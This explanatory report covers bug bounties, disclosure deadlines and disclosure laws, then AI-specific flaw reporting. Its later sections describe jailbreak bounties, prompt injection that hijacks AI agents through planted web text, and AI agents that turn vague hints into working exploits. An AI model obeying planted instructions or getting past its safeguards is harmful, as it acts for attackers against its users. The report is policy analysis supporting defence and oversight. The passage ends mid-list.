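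Lower public rewards make speculative reports less profitable, and higher private rewards give good researchers a reason to stay. But an outsider who finds a critical flaw on the first attempt gets a third of what an established researcher would. This makes it harder to attract newcomers, and a small group of productive newcomers supplied some of the most valuable reports in Google's 2024 study.

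Google has also widened the gap between its smaller and larger rewards. It cut some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their earlier level, but a complete attack on the browser can still earn $250,000, according to SecurityWeek. The top Android reward rose to $1.5 million. Google expected its total payments to increase in 2026 despite the cuts.

OpenAI has raised rewards more broadly since launching its security bounty in 2023, when it offered $200 to $20,000. It later increased the maximum to $100,000, and in November 2026 it more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoints of its ranges for medium, high and critical flaws. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one can still earn up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

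One OpenAI bonus multiplies the reward for a high-quality report. The company says a reliable proof of concept helps its engineers isolate the flaw and develop a fix. Another bonus grows as a researcher moves up a five-level loyalty scheme. OpenAI can probably handle the extra reports these bonuses encourage because its engineers use its own models to reproduce flaws and test repairs. A volunteer project with a seven-person security team has no comparable budget. These rewards are for conventional security flaws, and paying people to find harmful behaviour in a model raises different problems.

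### Deposits, reputation and paying for fixes

To keep paying rewards, programmes need a way to discourage weak reports without losing the good ones. One proposal is a deposit that the researcher gets back if the report is valid. In the earlier example, a report that cost $5 to produce and had a 1 per cent chance of earning $2,500 made an average profit of $20. With a $25 deposit, the same report would lose about $5 on average. A skilled researcher whose reports are valid half the time would lose an average of $12.50 in deposits per report, compared with an expected reward of $1,250.

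The right deposit depends on the share of speculative reports that are valid. If 5 per cent are valid, as at curl in 2025, the deposit would have to exceed $126 to make them unprofitable. That is a serious obstacle for a student or a researcher in a poor country. Researchers would also have to trust the firm not to reject a valid report and keep their money. A fair scheme would refund the deposit for an honest duplicate, because the second finder can't know about the first.

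Stenberg rejected fees for more practical reasons. Taking payments from many countries and handling disputes would create work for a project that was trying to reduce it, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings.

Bounty programs can limit submissions by reputation, which avoids handling money. GitHub now restricts people below a minimum "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of their past reports. HackerOne lets them make up to four submissions at first. The chance that at least one of the four is valid is about 48 per cent for a newcomer whose reports are valid 15 per cent of the time, and about 4 per cent for one whose reports are valid 1 per cent of the time.

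The limit works only if a new identity is hard to get. Stenberg found that lowering a user's reputation on HackerOne did little to deter newcomers, because they could open another account the following week. Stronger identity checks would help, although some legitimate researchers prefer to remain anonymous.

A firm that requires proof screens the report rather than the person who submitted it. It can reject a claim if the demonstration doesn't work, and an automated system may be able to check that before an engineer reads the report. But a demonstration can work and still show something that doesn't matter, so someone has to judge the consequences.

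Firms can also pay for fixes, which are now scarcer than vulnerability findings. While its vulnerability programme is closed, Google has directed researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to open-source projects. According to ThaiCERT, some of Google's other bounties also give extra credit for suggested fixes.

Proposed fixes are easier to screen than written claims. At curl, about 200 automated checks run on each proposed code change, and Stenberg said in January 2026 that nobody needed to spend time on a change until it passed them. He had not seen a flood of bad changes like the flood of bad reports. But outsiders usually can't fix closed products such as ChatGPT, because they can't see the code. A fix can also pass the tests and still be harmful. The one completely wrong finding in curl's batch of 45 proposed a change that would have created the vulnerability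 it warned about.

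## When must a software flaw be disclosed, and to whom?

Firms now receive valid vulnerability reports faster than they can fix the flaws, so many known vulnerabilities are waiting to be fixed. Until a flaw is made public, the finder and the firm know about a danger that users don't. Finders mostly decide when to tell the public. Governments increasingly specify which officials must be told before then.

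### From secrecy to deadlines

Vendors, the companies and projects that make software, have often preferred to keep flaws secret. In a 2001 essay, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre argued that researchers who published working attack code were arming criminals and had contributed to that year's internet worms. But a vendor has little reason to fix a flaw quickly if its customers don't know about it.

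In the 1990s, researchers who wanted faster repairs started the "full disclosure" movement. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) defines full disclosure as releasing all the technical details of a flaw, possibly without contacting the vendor. Users can then protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, and the vendor faces public pressure to fix the flaw. But attackers can also read the details before any patch exists.

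Coordinated disclosure is a compromise between secrecy and immediate publication. In its early form, the finder reported the flaw privately and the vendor chose when to publish it. Researchers who later joined Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, worked this way for more than a decade. According to Project Zero's explanation of its policy (2019, last updated 2025), many fixes took over six months and some never came.

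Under a deadline, the vendor no longer chooses when a flaw is disclosed. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that passes reports between finders and vendors, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero chose 90 days when Google set it up in 2014, and many other finders followed.

### How long should the deadline be?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a public body that sets a protected period, during which it keeps a flaw secret, and a vendor that decides when to release a patch. Releasing a patch sooner costs the vendor more money. Delay harms its customers, but the vendor bears only part of that harm, so it typically patches later than would be best for society.

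A shorter protected period gives the vendor a stronger reason to patch quickly, because attacks on its customers increase once the flaw is public. But if the vendor misses the deadline, users are exposed to those attacks. The best policy is therefore generally to publish after a limited delay, rather than immediately or never. The vendor sometimes releases its patch on the day the period ends.

An invented example shows what the best disclosure deadline depends on. A vendor with no deadline takes 120 days to fix a flaw. While the flaw is secret, it does an average of $1,000 of harm a day, since attackers may have found it themselves. Once it is public and unpatched, it does $10,000 of harm a day. A vendor with a deadline either patches on the last day or is 30 days late, and shorter deadlines make lateness more likely.

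| Deadline | Chance that the fix is late | Expected harm if secret flaws do $1,000 a day | Expected harm if secret flaws do $5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $120,000 | $600,000 |
| 90 days | 5% | $105,000 | $465,000 |
| 60 days | 10% | $90,000 | $330,000 |
| 30 days | 50% | $180,000 | $300,000 |

With the lower figure, 60 days is the best of these choices. If attackers become more likely to find the flaw, so that keeping it secret does $5,000 of harm a day, 30 days is best even though the vendor is late half the time. But if the vendor were late 80 per cent of the time, a 30-day deadline would lead to $390,000 of harm and 60 days would be better again. So the right deadline depends on how quickly attackers find flaws and how quickly vendors can fix them.

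Arora and colleagues also considered the argument that vendors need time to write good patches, but in their model a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. They found that the public body can set a shorter period when some users can protect themselves without a patch, although this can leave the other users worse off.

### Do vendors patch faster after disclosure?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) tested part of the argument using records from the CERT Coordination Center and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities. At any given moment, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if a vendor had a 1 per cent chance of releasing a patch on any day while the flaw was secret, users would wait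 100 days on average. Publication would raise the daily chance to about 2.5 per cent and cut the average wait to about 40 days.

Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly when someone other than CERT published them. Open-source projects responded faster than companies selling closed software. Nobody assigned disclosure at random, so published flaws may have differed from secret ones in ways the records don't show. Still, the effect is large, and it appeared in a second set of data. The effect reflects how vendors respond to publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to work mainly through the threat of publication.

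The harm to users is harder to measure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used data on attempted attacks and found that flaws with published patches attracted more attacks than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. When a vendor patched a flaw that nobody had published, attacks jumped and then declined. Releasing a patch also discloses the flaw, because it shows attackers where the weakness was.

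Attackers also exploit flaws that have been kept secret. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for an average of 312 days. After disclosure, attacks became far more common, in some cases up to 100,000 times more. The early attacks were few, but users could not have prevented them by installing an update.

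### Project Zero's record

Vendors nearly always meet Project Zero's deadline. By July 2025, the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and had published only 95 of them without a patch. In 2015, it began allowing 14 extra days if the vendor promised a fix within that time. Of the 1,927 flaws since then, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 in the extra 14 days.

These figures don't show how long the repairs would have taken without a deadline. Project Zero's comparison with its researchers' earlier experience suggests they would have taken much longer, and the team also reports that one vendor's responses became 40 per cent faster over seven years. But there is no comparison group, and other pressures on vendors grew over the same period.

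Schoen (2022), who worked on the team, reports that the average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021. About two-thirds of that fall came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, whose average dropped from 63 days to 29. The drop may simply reflect a change in which products Project Zero examined. Apple's average fell from 71 to 64 days and Microsoft's from 85 to 76, while Google's rose from 49 to 53.

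Vendors may also fix the flaws Project Zero reports first because they expect the team to carry out its threat to publish. Schoen warned that Project Zero's reports could be outliers for this reason, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of others. A deadline could therefore speed up the repair of one flaw while delaying work on more serious flaws that have no deadline. Project Zero responds that more finders should set deadlines.

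Project Zero also defends publishing a flaw when no patch exists. A working attack often needs several flaws, and a typical report describes only one. Project Zero argued that anyone able to build the rest of the attack could usually find another flaw to use instead. This was plausible when building an attack took scarce skill, but AI has since made that work much quicker.

The team has made exceptions, extending the deadline in 10 of 2,103 cases and allowing 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of design flaws in computer processors.

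### Announcing a flaw without describing it

A fix protects users only after they install it. If the maker of a phone's graphics chip repairs its driver, the software that lets the phone use the chip, the phone company still has to add the repaired driver to its own update. The owner then has to install that update. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, called the delay before the phone company acts the "upstream patch gap".

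To shorten this gap, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the vendor, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline. The phone company then knows that a fix should be coming and can ask for it. Project Zero kept the 90-day deadline and still publishes details 30 days after any fix that meets it.

Willis argued that this would not help attackers, because the announcement contains no technical details. The security writer Bruce Schneier had mixed feelings about the change (*Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page listed several flaws the team had reported to Apple on 30 October. The entries name components such as "Image Frameworks" but do not describe the flaws.

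### Deadlines when AI can find the same flaw

A 90-day deadline made sense if attackers were unlikely to find the same flaw within 90 days. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND (2017) studied a private collection of about 200 attack tools and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) estimated 15 to 20 per cent a year for the software they examined. On those estimates, the chance that someone else would find a particular flaw within 90 days was roughly 1 to 5 per cent.

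Two major finders of software flaws, Anthropic and Project Zero, decided in November 2026 that the risk had become much higher. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different finders are rediscovering the same flaws more often as AI models improve, though it gives no rate. Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers with similar tools can presumably do the same.

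| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous deadline | 90 days | 90 days |
| New deadline | 90 days at first, 60 from 2 February 2027 and 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for others, if reported from 1 January 2027 |
| Technical details if a patch comes early | Published on the deadline day | Published 30 days after the patch, instead of 45 |
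| Main exceptions | Flaws already public or under attack; rare cases such as Spectre | Flaws under attack (7 days); software that is hard to update; changes to technical standards |

Project Zero also ended the 14-day extension and the extra 30 days after a fix. If a vendor releases a patch on day 85, the details now come out five days later instead of 30. If it releases the patch on day 20, they come out 70 days later instead of 30, so users get more time to update when a vendor patches early. Silvanovich doubts that this time helps much, because AI can often work out an attack from a patch almost immediately.

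Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. Silvanovich argues that it should not, because a serious flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a minor one. She is right about that, but attackers can do more harm with a serious flaw, and hurrying its repair may be no more burdensome. This supports Anthropic's shorter deadline for severe flaws. Project Zero has less need to vary its deadline because it reports only fairly serious flaws, and a single deadline is easier to automate.

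The vendors Project Zero consulted feared that cutting the deadline immediately would expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws. They also warned that firms unable to meet the new deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore phasing in the change. This fits the worked example, in which a 30-day deadline helps only if vendors can usually meet it or come close.

Finders also have to enforce their deadlines for the threat of publication to work. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet published some high-severity and critical flaws that were past its old 90-day limit, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The delay may well have protected users, but a vendor that sees deadlines slip has less reason to hurry next time. Anthropic says it will reduce the burden on maintainers by sending a patch where possible and by agreeing on a pace with a project before sending it many reports.

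Even a short period of secrecy may fail. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes fixing a flaw in cohttp, a library for web software. Within minutes of publishing the proposed fix, he saw outsiders testing his server for that flaw. He then found that his own AI agents could work out the attack from a rough idea of the problem. This is one maintainer's experience, but it weakens the assumption that a vague announcement is harmless. Project Zero's announcements reveal less than he gave his agents, since they name the product but not the type of flaw.

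Valsorda (2026) goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, arguing that confidentiality now matters far less because anyone can get much the same information from an AI model. He thinks the scarce work is deciding which findings are real. This is a change from when he led security for the Go programming language and taught new colleagues that they owed people who reported flaws a quick response in return for confidential information. By contrast, Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process run by people who trust one another.

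Such trust matters most when several vendors use the same faulty code. If one releases a patch early, it exposes the others' customers. In *PHP2Shell*, which covers flaws in a language that runs many websites, Moussouris (2026) expects many more of these cases as people use AI to examine widely shared code. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI drew on the PHP case for a five-stage plan in which a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Each extra person told can start preparing a repair but might also leak the flaw.

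### When reporting a flaw can lead to court

People who find flaws need legal protection as well as a deadline, because testing a system without permission can be a crime. The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which also lets companies sue. In 2008, Boston's transit authority got a court order that stopped three students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at a conference. In 2024, a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for entering a company's database with a password he had found in its software, although he had exposed a leak of customer data.

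Such cases are rare, but they can discourage people who will never face one. In a 2015 survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, 60 per cent of the security researchers who responded said fear of legal action might stop them from working with a vendor on disclosure. The respondents were volunteers, so the true share could differ.

In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for a flaw or helping to correct one, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make products safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

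The policy is weaker than a safe harbour in law, because a later administration can withdraw it and it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. In 2021 the governor of Missouri called for the prosecution of a newspaper reporter who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a state website. The reporter had told the state and waited for it to fix the site before publishing. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges, but the federal policy would not have prevented them.

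Some countries legally protect people who look for flaws. Since 2023, Belgium has let people test systems without the owner's permission if they intend no harm, do only what the test requires, and promptly tell the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They cannot publish without the centre's agreement. Portugal adopted a similar exemption in December 2025. The finder must report immediately, seek no profit beyond ordinary pay, and, within 10 days of the repair, delete any data obtained.

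These laws protect finders better than a promise from prosecutors does, but finders give up some control over publication. A Belgian researcher facing a slow vendor cannot simply set a 90-day deadline and publish when it passes. Nobody seems to have measured whether such laws lead people to report more flaws. Companies can also offer finders protection, as most bug bounties do, but only for the companies' own systems.

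### Laws on who must tell whom

Some laws require organisations to give outsiders a channel for reporting flaws. Others require organisations to report to the state, and these reporting laws differ greatly in what they cover.

| Rule | Who must tell whom | How fast | Penalty or protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order to federal agencies (2020) | Agencies tell the public how to report flaws | Within 180 days of the order | No fines; agencies promise not to pursue good-faith finders |
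| UK device rule (2024) | Makers of consumer smart devices publish a contact and say when finders will get a reply | Before sale | Fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (from September 2026) | Manufacturers tell national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency about exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
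| US critical-infrastructure law (2022) | Operators tell the US cybersecurity agency about serious incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents and 24 for payments, once the final rule applies | Subpoenas for silence; nobody can sue over the contents of a report |
| China's vulnerability rule (2021) | Makers tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products | Two days | Fines; a ban on passing unpublished flaws to most foreigners |

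**US federal agencies.** The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered most civilian agencies to run a vulnerability disclosure programme and gave them two years to include every system the public can reach online. This order has the clearest measured result of the five. By the end of 2022, outsiders had reported more than 1,300 valid flaws through CISA's platform, and agencies had fixed about 84 per cent of them. Some of these flaws might have been reported anyway, but few agencies had a channel for such reports before the order.

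Since April 2024, UK law has required makers of devices such as baby monitors and smart speakers to publish a way for anyone to report a flaw. It does not require them to fix the flaws reported. In regular surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, the consultancy Copper Horse found that the share of device makers worldwide with a disclosure policy rose from about 10 per cent in 2018 to more than a third in 2024. Most of that increase came before the law took effect, though makers had known for years that it was coming.

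Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a patch or other remedy, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users.

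The manufacturer files one report, usually to the response team in the country where it has its main base. That team passes the report to its counterparts wherever the product is sold, and ENISA normally receives it at the same time. A team may delay sharing the report with the other countries in exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Open-source stewards, organisations that support free software for commercial use, must also report if they help develop the product. The Act exempts them from fines, and it exempts small firms from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. Anyone may use the same platform to report voluntarily, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page.

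The duty is less than three months old, so it is too early to measure its effect. It starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of an attack, so a firm that does not monitor for attacks has less to report. From December 2027, the Act will also require manufacturers to test their products regularly, fix vulnerabilities promptly and run a coordinated disclosure policy, which should make it harder for them to use ignorance as an excuse.

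**US critical infrastructure.** The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022, covers attacks, so an operator that finds a flaw nobody has exploited need not report it. The duty to report attacks begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, but the agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026. Regulators may not use a report to punish the organisation that filed it, a protection close to the one pilots have under aviation reporting.

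**China.** A company that learns of a flaw in its product must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, even if nobody has exploited the flaw and no patch exists. People who find a flaw may report it to the product's vendor, even if the vendor is abroad, but they may not give unpublished details to other foreign organisations. In 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used around the world, and told the project that maintained it. The ministry then suspended an information-sharing partnership with the company for six months, reportedly because Alibaba had not told the ministry promptly.

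### Who else might use the reports?

Collections of unpatched flaws are valuable to attackers, who have stolen them before. Reuters reported in 2017 that hackers had broken into Microsoft's internal database of unfixed flaws in 2013. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools from the US National Security Agency. One used a Windows flaw that the agency had reportedly kept to itself for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch a month before the leak, but many computers still lacked it when the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals and businesses that May.

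A state that receives reports of software flaws may also want to use them for hacking. In *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports made under China's rule can reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence agency that conducts hacking. Microsoft said in 2022 that Chinese state groups had increased their use of previously unknown flaws, and linked the increase to the rule's first full year. The timing is consistent with such a link, but neither source could follow a particular report from a company to an attack. In 2025, after Chinese groups attacked its SharePoint software, Microsoft stopped sending early code demonstrating flaws to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government.

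In a 2023 open letter, more than 50 security specialists warned that the EU's plans would give dozens of government agencies access to a live list of unpatched flaws, which hackers could steal or the agencies themselves could exploit. They wanted the EU to ban the use of the reports for intelligence or attacks, and not to require any report until 72 hours after a fix was available.

The objection is much stronger against China's rule than against the EU's. China's rule covers every flaw a company learns about, including those no attacker has found. The EU's covers only flaws that are already being exploited, so a leak would tell more attackers about a flaw but would not expose one that had been safe. The EU's list should also be fairly short, since CISA's public catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities has recently grown by only about 200 a year. If companies waited for a patch before reporting,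 as the letter proposed, the authorities could not warn anyone during the attack.

A ban on offensive use would still be worth having, although outsiders could hardly check whether intelligence agencies obeyed it. The EU limits the danger differently, by asking for only general information in the first three days, but this would have offered more protection a few years ago. If an AI agent can turn a rough description into a working attack, as Madhavapeddy's did, even a brief early warning needs nearly the same security as the full report.

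## Can bounties and outside flaw reports work for AI models?

Software companies developed bug bounties and disclosure deadlines for flaws that a second person can reproduce and an engineer can repair. Some flaws in AI systems are ordinary vulnerabilities of this kind, such as a bug that lets one chatbot customer read another's messages. Other flaws are patterns in a model's answers, which are harder to report, check and fix.

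### When the flaw is in a model's answers

Suppose a model always gives the right figure when asked in English for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller, but when asked in Swahili, it gives double the safe dose in one answer out of 100. Nobody is attacking the model, so this is a limitation and not a vulnerability, but following the wrong answer could still poison someone.

An engineer who receives a report of this error will probably fail to reproduce it. Ten attempts give only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a wrong dose, and a 95 per cent chance takes about 300. Brown and Jaycox write that when Google's bounty staff can't reproduce a reported answer, they don't know whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the model gives that answer only about once in a hundred times. Closely related models can also answer differently, and a flaw can disappear and come back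 as a model's training changes.

Once the engineer has seen the wrong dose, someone has to decide whether it counts as a flaw. Every model makes some mistakes, so the developer needs a policy on which ones matter and how often it will tolerate them. Even an error rate of 1 per cent would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers a year if people asked the question in Swahili a million times a year.

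A repair may work only partly or cause a new problem. More training on Swahili medical texts might correct the dose for this painkiller but not for others, or it might make the model refuse harmless questions about medicine.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) explains that flaws often carry over between models with similar training data or designs. A tester who reports a flaw to only one developer may therefore leave users of other developers' models in danger.

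Some people doubt that AI flaws need special treatment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes their view that a leak of customer data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database command or a cleverly worded request to a chatbot. This argument is persuasive for leaks, but it doesn't apply to the Swahili dose example, where nobody has broken into anything.

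### A proposal for shared flaw reports

In 2025 *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper by Shayne Longpre, Ruth Appel and 32 colleagues, proposed a reporting system that would cover both kinds of flaw. Longpre and Appel summarise the case for it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Many outsiders who find flaws never report them, because they lack legal protection or don't know whom to tell. Others tell one developer but not the rest. Longpre told Stanford HAI that people either email the developer discreetly about a flaw and never hear of it again, or shame the company on social media, neither of which ensures a fix.

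The proposal starts with a standard form on which the tester identifies the model, gives the time of the test, explains how to reproduce the flaw, names the policy the flaw violates, and adds tags that help the developer set priorities. If the flaw is in the model's answers, the tester should also state how often the bad answer appears.

This last item would help most with the Swahili dose. A tester might report 10 wrong answers to 1,000 Swahili prompts and none to 1,000 English ones. The true Swahili error rate is then probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent. The developer can run the same prompts to try to reproduce the error, and run them again after a repair to see whether the rate has fallen.

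Many developers now offer only an email address for reporting flaws. Longpre and Appel want them to let testers report anonymously and follow the progress of a repair, and to consider rewards for safety flaws as well as security flaws. Developers would also promise not to sue testers who follow the rules. Terms of service can forbid "automatic data collection", which might include using a script to send 1,000 prompts. An earlier proposal, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, paired this legal protection with a "technical" safe harbour, under which companies would also agree not to penalise testers in other ways, such as closing their accounts.

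The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every developer, data supplier, hosting service and app maker that the flaw might affect, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the delay before publication and handle requests for more time. The CERT Coordination Center has long done similar work for software, but it is harder to identify who needs to know about an AI flaw because companies often build models into their products without telling the public.

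The centre would have several problems that a good form cannot solve. Developers have different policies, so one may regard an answer as a flaw while another allows it. The centre could not order developers to fix flaws, and its threat to publish would be weak if everyone knew that publication would expose users to a flaw no developer could fix. Its files would be worth stealing because they would describe unpatched flaws. It would also need money and staff to triage reports, when AI tools have already flooded software bounty programmes with them.

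In April 2025 the team was planning a prototype website and discussing a pilot of the centre with possible partners. Longpre acknowledged that companies would have to change their policies for any of it to work.

### What AI vendors exclude

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these, 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent had a disclosure programme without payment and 8 per cent offered only a contact address. The other 36 per cent had no public channel. Only 48 companies, or 18 per cent, mentioned flaws specific to AI.

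Those 48 accepted some types of flaw much more readily than others. The counts below are small because many policies named only a few types.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by studying its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hidden text that makes a model obey an attacker) | 10 | 4 |
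| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (a false statement presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors mostly accept a flaw if they can describe the damage in ordinary security terms, such as stolen data, but they more often exclude flaws that result in a bad answer, such as the Swahili dose.

Eight vendors said they excluded such flaws because they had no demonstrable impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, five because the flaws were hard to reproduce, and two because they could not patch them. Lack of demonstrable impact is a fair reason when a user coaxes a chatbot into being rude, but less so when a chatbot gives the wrong dose to a user who wasn't trying to make it fail.

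Low rewards don't seem to be the main obstacle. Of the 33 bounties that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less.

Much of the harm that reaches the news falls under these exclusions. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies heavily on the press, and the press is more likely to notice an offensive chatbot than a quietly repaired data leak. The gap is still large enough to suggest that bounties cover a narrow part of what goes wrong. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and some vendors have since widened theirs.

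### Bounties for bad behaviour

In 2021, Twitter offered one of the first bounties for finding flaws in a model's behaviour. It had already found bias in its photo-cropping tool and largely stopped using it, and it released the code for outsiders to examine. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won the first prize of $3,500. He altered artificial faces and showed that the tool favoured those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Twitter let entrants publish their findings, but it risked little by doing so because it was already abandoning the tool.

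The current programmes at the large AI developers offer more money for narrower sets of flaws.

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Nothing about a jailbreak without permission, even after a repair |
| OpenAI, biology (private) | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset biology test | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
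| OpenAI, safety (public) | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | Reportedly $7,500 | Not stated at launch |
| Google, AI products | Attacks that change a victim's data, leak private information or copy a model | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | The flaw, after giving Google time to fix it |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably get past a model's safeguards whatever the question. As of May 2026, the company gives accepted applicants free access to a test version of its latest model and a set of harmful biology questions. It pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The top reward has risen from $15,000 in an early round to $25,000 and then $35,000.

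In an earlier Anthropic test, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to defeat a new set of filters, according to MSPowerUser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. Anthropic reported that none of them found a universal jailbreak. If participants were equally likely to succeed in any hour, that would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most about one success per 1,000 hours, which is useful evidence of safety but not proof. In a public challenge in February 2025, on a revised version of the filters, four people passed every level within a week and Anthropic paid out $55,000.

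In July 2026, OpenAI turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Its announcement gave no results from earlier rounds. To win the previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), an entrant needed a single prompt that would get answers to five questions without triggering moderation. The non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

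OpenAI's public safety bounty, launched in March 2026, excludes jailbreaks. It covers AI agents, which can browse the web or act in other software for a user. An attack that uses planted text to hijack someone's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule spares the triage team from dealing with failures that occur once in a hundred attempts. But if an attack works 10 per cent of the time and the attacker plants the text on a web page that 1,000 agents read, it would hijack about 100 of them, and the person who reported it would earn nothing. The reported maximum reward of $7,500 is also far below the $172,000 figure that Pogorelec gives for conventional security flaws at OpenAI.

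Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It pays for flaws that let an attacker do things such as change a victim's account. Google doesn't think a bounty is the right way to deal with bad content, Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports, so it directs people who find such content to the feedback tools inside its products.

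Google has published more about the number of reports and the amount paid than about the results. By December 2024 it had received over 140 reports on its generative AI products, acted on roughly 23 of them and paid more than $50,000. By October 2025 it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, though that total may cover a wider range of products.

None of these programmes clearly covers the Swahili dose. Anthropic's bounty and OpenAI's private bounty pay only for biology jailbreaks, and Google would send the tester to a feedback button. OpenAI's safety bounty comes closest because it considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A developer could still reject the report if it didn't know how to correct the model's Swahili.

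### Permission to test

A tester may need legal protection even when there is no reward. The US Justice Department's policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Someone who tests whether a model gives wrong doses is checking its reliability and may not be looking for a security flaw.

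In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour that companies on its platform can adopt for AI research. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* protects good-faith testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include the wrong dose. A company that adopts it promises to:

- exempt the tester from terms of service that would get in the way
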